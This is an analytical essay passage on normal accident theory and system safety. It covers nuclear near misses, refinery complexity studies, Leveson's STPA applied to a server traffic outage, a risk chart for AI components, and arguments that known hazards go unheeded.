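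Nuclear weapons are an especially hard case to interpret. Scott Sagan collected accidents and near misses from the US nuclear forces and asked whether Perrow's theory or the high-reliability theory explained them better. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he found the high-reliability theory inadequate. He also added to Perrow's account that people can take in only so much information, so in an organisation with high turnover and little time, solutions are matched to problems almost at random. He further argued that groups within the organisation protect their own interests, which made training ineffective and often kept anyone from learning from accidents.

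Leveson and colleagues reply that the same near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how good its defences were. The lack of a detonation doesn't settle which. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were 20 near misses and each had a one in ten chance of ending in a detonation. The chance of no detonation would be about 12 per cent, which is lucky but not astonishing. If each had a one in a hundred chance, it would be about 82 per cent. The lack of a detonation is therefore evidence against the most pessimistic estimates, but it fits a wide range of others.

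### How long "eventually" is

Suppose a plant has one chance in 10,000 of a system accident each year. Over 40 years, its chance of having at least one is about 0.4 per cent. For 100 such plants, the chance of at least one accident over the same period is about 33 per cent, and for 1,000 it is about 98 per cent. Even a single plant would be certain to have an accident if it ran for ever, but people deciding whether to build one need the figure for 40 years.

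Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarise, make this objection when they write that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes". They think Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree partly because both neglect time, and in their own account they apply the two theories to different periods in an organisation's life.

At first, staff follow the procedures and the training works, so the organisation has few accidents, as the high-reliability researchers would expect. The good record then makes people complacent. Workers find quicker ways to do their jobs, and nothing goes wrong. Scott Snook, who studied military accidents, called this "practical drift", the "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure". Eventually an emergency or a special mission forces the parts of the organisation to depend closely on one another again.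 Each part expects the others to follow the written procedures, but they no longer do. The organisation is now tightly coupled and its staff no longer understand it, so Perrow's theory applies.

Snook investigated a case in which two US fighters shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighters had first flown past to look at them. Many small mistakes and mismatches between organisations had combined during an operation of more than 1,000 sorties.

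The reconciliation gives managers the useful advice to look for drift while the record is still good. But it is hard to test as an explanation, because after any accident a defender of the high-reliability theory can say that the organisation must already have stopped being highly reliable. Williams and Yampolskiy expect that response.

### Measuring complexity in refineries

Testing Perrow's theory properly requires measuring complexity without looking at the accidents. Perrow gave no method for this, which is partly why Hopkins calls the theory's concepts ill-defined. Frederick Wolf attempted such a measurement in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), one of very few tests of the theory.

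Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, describes the measure that Wolf had developed by 2000. Wolf represented a refinery as process units, pipes and the nodes where they meet. At these nodes, operators monitor and control quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. From this representation he calculated an index of complexity, the largest number of different states the refinery could be in.

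The number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of nodes. If every node has three quantities and each can be low, normal or high, one node has 27 possible states, two have 729, and ten have about 206 trillion. As with the pairs of alarms at Milford Haven, most of these states will be harmless or physically impossible.

Wolf found that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, then studied 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. He treated a refinery's available resources as a factor in its coupling, and found a relationship between resources and reliability that was significant at the 0.01 level. If there were no relationship, chance would produce one at least that strong in about one sample in a hundred.

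These results agree with Perrow, but complexity is hard to separate from size. A refinery with more pipes and units has more possible states and more places to leak. Suppose each pipe joint leaks on average once in 10,000 years, regardless of what happens elsewhere. A refinery with 5,000 joints will average one leak every two years, while one with 20,000 joints will average two a year. The larger refinery will score higher for complexity and have four times as many releases, even though none of them involves a complex interaction.

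Age is another possible explanation. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) quotes Hopkins on a study of US refineries in which the largest and most complex were also the oldest, because their complexity had built up over time. Old refineries may also have more corroded pipes, like the one that broke at Milford Haven. The result about resources has a similar weakness, since money can buy better maintenance as well as more slack.

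Wolf's measure also counts accidents that fall outside Perrow's theory. A worn seal, for example, can cause a release or a fire without any unanticipated interaction. A stricter test would compare refineries of similar size and age, and investigators who did not know the complexity scores would classify each accident as a system accident or a component failure accident. Perrow's theory would have much more support if complexity predicted system accidents better than it predicted component failure accidents.

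Sammarco tried to measure complexity in computer systems more generally, including common-mode connections. He drew a system's requirements as a network of variables joined by arrows and counted the arrows leaving each variable. If an engineer drew an arrow from the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack sensor to every function its false reading disturbed, the sensor would score nine, while Perrow's heater would score two.

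Sammarco asked 32 people to use simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. They rated the complex version worse, and five of his 15 measures correlated with how predictable, observable or usable they found the system. So at least some of what makes a system confusing can be measured. But the experiment can't show whether the same measures predict accidents, because it only simulated a lighting system.

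### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) treats accidents as failures of control, which happen when a system's controls do not adequately handle a broken part, an outside disturbance or an unsafe interaction between working parts. The controls include managers and regulators as well as valves and computers. They are meant to enforce constraints, such as keeping liquid out of a pipe meant for gas.

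A controller needs accurate information about what it controls, which the operators at the Texas City refinery lacked in 2005. *Sources of technology failure* recounts that an instrument there measured the liquid in a tower only up to ten feet, so the operators could not tell that it had passed 80. The tower overflowed and the refinery exploded.

An accident at a chemical reactor in England shows how a loss can happen without a broken part. A computer controlled the catalyst that drove the reaction and the water that cooled it. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all its settings alone and sound an alarm. The computer had just added the catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. As instructed, it sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low rate. The reactor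 overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the air.

Leveson concludes that more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident, because every part met its specification. She calls both this accident and the loss of Ariane 5 system accidents, a broader use of the term than Perrow's.

Her approach also challenges Perrow's argument that these accidents are inevitable because nobody can foresee every combination of failures. Dulac and colleagues reply that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Engineers can prevent whole classes of accident by replacing a dangerous material, simplifying a design or separating its parts. At the English reactor, a rule that the cooling water must reach a safe rate before the computer adds any catalyst would have protected against low gearbox oil and against faults nobody had thought of.

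Such a rule depends on how well the people who write it understand the system. Leaving everything alone after a fault was also a general rule, and it must have looked cautious. Leveson acknowledges this kind of problem in the history of steam power. High-pressure boilers often exploded in the first half of the nineteenth century, and added safety devices did not help because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler. They learned how to reduce the accidents only after the middle of the century. This history suggests that engineers can eventually make a new technology safer, but people may have to operate it before engineers understand it.

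It is also easy to describe almost any accident as inadequate control once it has happened, so the approach should be judged by whether it finds hazards beforehand.

### A hazard analysis of moving traffic

Leveson's method for doing this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An engineer could have applied its four steps to one action of Microsoft's traffic management, "move traffic to another server group".

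The engineer begins by naming the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is that customers cannot reach their email. The hazard is that a group of servers receives more traffic than it can handle, so the constraint is that traffic management must never send a group more traffic than its capacity.

The next step is to draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system. Traffic management moves requests between server groups and receives information about which servers have stopped responding. Engineers set its rules and can override it. Another automatic function can send Teams traffic to the same servers, so it belongs in the diagram too.

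The engineer then considers how the action could be unsafe. STPA provides a standard set of possibilities.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic does not move when it should | A group loses its network connection | Its users stay cut off |
| Traffic moves when it should not | A group is failing from overload and its neighbour is nearly full | The overload spreads |
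| Traffic moves too early or too late | Users return when only a few servers have restarted | Those servers fail again |
| The movement stops too soon or goes on too long | Several groups have failed, and their traffic keeps moving | The remaining groups fail too |

Finally, the engineer asks why the unsafe action might occur. When a server stops responding, traffic management cannot distinguish a broken disk from too much work. It may also treat the other servers as healthy and able to take more traffic, when maintenance has removed some of them and Teams has just added to the load. The engineer uses these explanations to set requirements, such as measuring the load at the destination and refusing requests above a limit.

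The analysis would therefore have identified the most important hazard, that rerouting can spread an overload, even if no one knew what would cause the first overload. But it could easily have missed the defective lock, because the drawing shows groups of servers and the signals between them, not the code inside each server. An engineer might suspect that a server's true capacity was lower than its measured capacity, but nothing in the drawing would lead them to suspect a lock or the newest machines.

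If engineers had missed the defect, the new limit could also have been useless. In the invented figures used earlier for the outage, the lock is fully busy at 1.25 times the normal load, when the processor is only about 63 per cent busy. A limit set at 80 per cent of the processor's capacity would have allowed 1.6 times the normal load, and the servers would have failed well before that. A limit on how long requests wait would have worked better, because a long queue delays them whatever its cause.

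Among older methods, failure modes and effects analysis takes each part in turn and traces what would happen if it failed, while fault tree analysis starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Either method could have led engineers at the English reactor to ask what would happen if the computer broke down, but to overlook what would happen if it followed its instructions. Leveson complains that many fault trees contain a box labelled "Software Fails", which doesn't help when the software does what its designers intended.

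STPA isn't better at everything, though. In the 737 MAX, one false reading disturbed nine functions, and the natural way to find that danger was to trace the effects of a failed part. An STPA of the stabiliser alone might have found the repeated nose-down movements without connecting them to the shaking control column and the conflicting displays.

The traffic example also benefits from hindsight. Before the outage, the same method would have produced many scenarios for many different actions, and somebody would have had to decide which ones to spend money on. Dunn's memo about the injection pumps was likewise one of many concerns, and it didn't get enough attention. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would give separate teams the same design before it went into service, then count how many of the later accidents each team had listed, how many hours it had spent, and how many false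 alarms it had raised.

### Rating AI systems

Williams and Yampolskiy adapted Perrow's chart to quickly rate the risk that an AI component brings to a larger system. An analyst judges the coupling and the complexity of interactions around the component, then reads the risk of a system accident from the chart.

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderately complex interactions | Complex interactions |
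|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The analyst repeats the rating for everything the component's output can affect, and estimates the greatest possible damage, how quickly it could happen, and whether a person would notice and be able to step in. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's movements get a medium rating because small changes in a room can alter its path a lot. Williams and Yampolskiy put the greatest damage at a few hundred dollars, but they note in a footnote that a similar robot became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person.

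The mistake is instructive because a robot vacuum cleaner is among the simplest of such systems. The rating of its complexity may have been reasonable, but estimating the harm correctly required imagining a person lying on the floor. Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the difference between linear and complex interactions is subjective, since a system that baffles a beginner may seem simple to an experienced operator. Two analysts could therefore rate the same system differently, as Perrow's critics would expect.

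A table organised around what a component affects can also draw attention away from what affects the component. The Cloudflare outage, for example, began with the bot model's input file. Williams and Yampolskiy's definition of coupling includes the data a component receives, so a careful analyst could have counted the file. But the analyst would have had to know about the database query that produced it.

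If the rating is medium or higher, they recommend reducing the complexity around the AI component and adding centralised control. But in their own summary of Perrow, centralisation reduces complexity and increases coupling. The advice could therefore move a system both left and up in the table. From the middle of the table, one step in each direction leaves the rating at medium.

Williams and Yampolskiy are more convincing about tools that explain what an AI system is doing. They describe a simulated household robot that could report why it had failed, for instance that an object was too far away to reach. The reports were right about 90 per cent of the time and helped inexperienced users correct the failures. But when such a tool is wrong, it can delay the diagnosis. They think a machine that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading reason.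 The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island also delayed the diagnosis, and a fluent written explanation might be even harder to doubt. Williams and Yampolskiy think the danger is limited if the tool is accurate enough, if its errors stay small, or if operators know to question it.

### Hazards that people already knew about

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues reject the idea that disasters usually come from unforeseeable interactions. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of model performance.) They argue that in cases such as *Challenger*, Bhopal and Three Mile Island, people knew about the hazards beforehand but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons.

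Kroll and colleagues cite Silicon Valley Bank as one example. Its risk staff ran a test that showed how badly rising interest rates would hurt the bank, and they responded by changing the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, and losses on the bank's bonds set off the run that destroyed it. Kroll and colleagues see similar habits in companies that build AI, such as treating benchmark scores as proof of safety and rewarding staff for releases.

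They also argue that a system can be unsafe even if all its parts are safe, and cite Perrow's point that unforeseen interactions can cause disasters. This is compatible with their main claim, because people can know about a hazard without knowing every way it could arise. Microsoft did not know about the lock, but it had already seen rerouted traffic spread an outage. In such a case, acting on the known hazard may be enough to prevent an accident.

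Perrow's complaint about accident investigators also applies to Kroll and colleagues' evidence for their main claim, because their paper starts from disasters and leaves out cases where people ignored similar warnings and no harm followed. Still, Perrow himself thought that large, avoidable mistakes had caused most of the famous disasters, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests.

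Kroll and colleagues recommend giving critics the power to stop a project. Appointing someone to argue the other side achieves little if colleagues treat the objections as a formality. *Challenger*'s engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, and NASA launched anyway. Before it is under pressure to go ahead, the organisation has to decide which concerns will stop a launch.

Large internet companies already do something like this with an error budget. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the company delays new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can usually override the rule, but they have to justify doing so. However, an error budget measures only failures that have already happened, so Microsoft's defective lock could have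 remained in the gateway for three months without using any of the budget.
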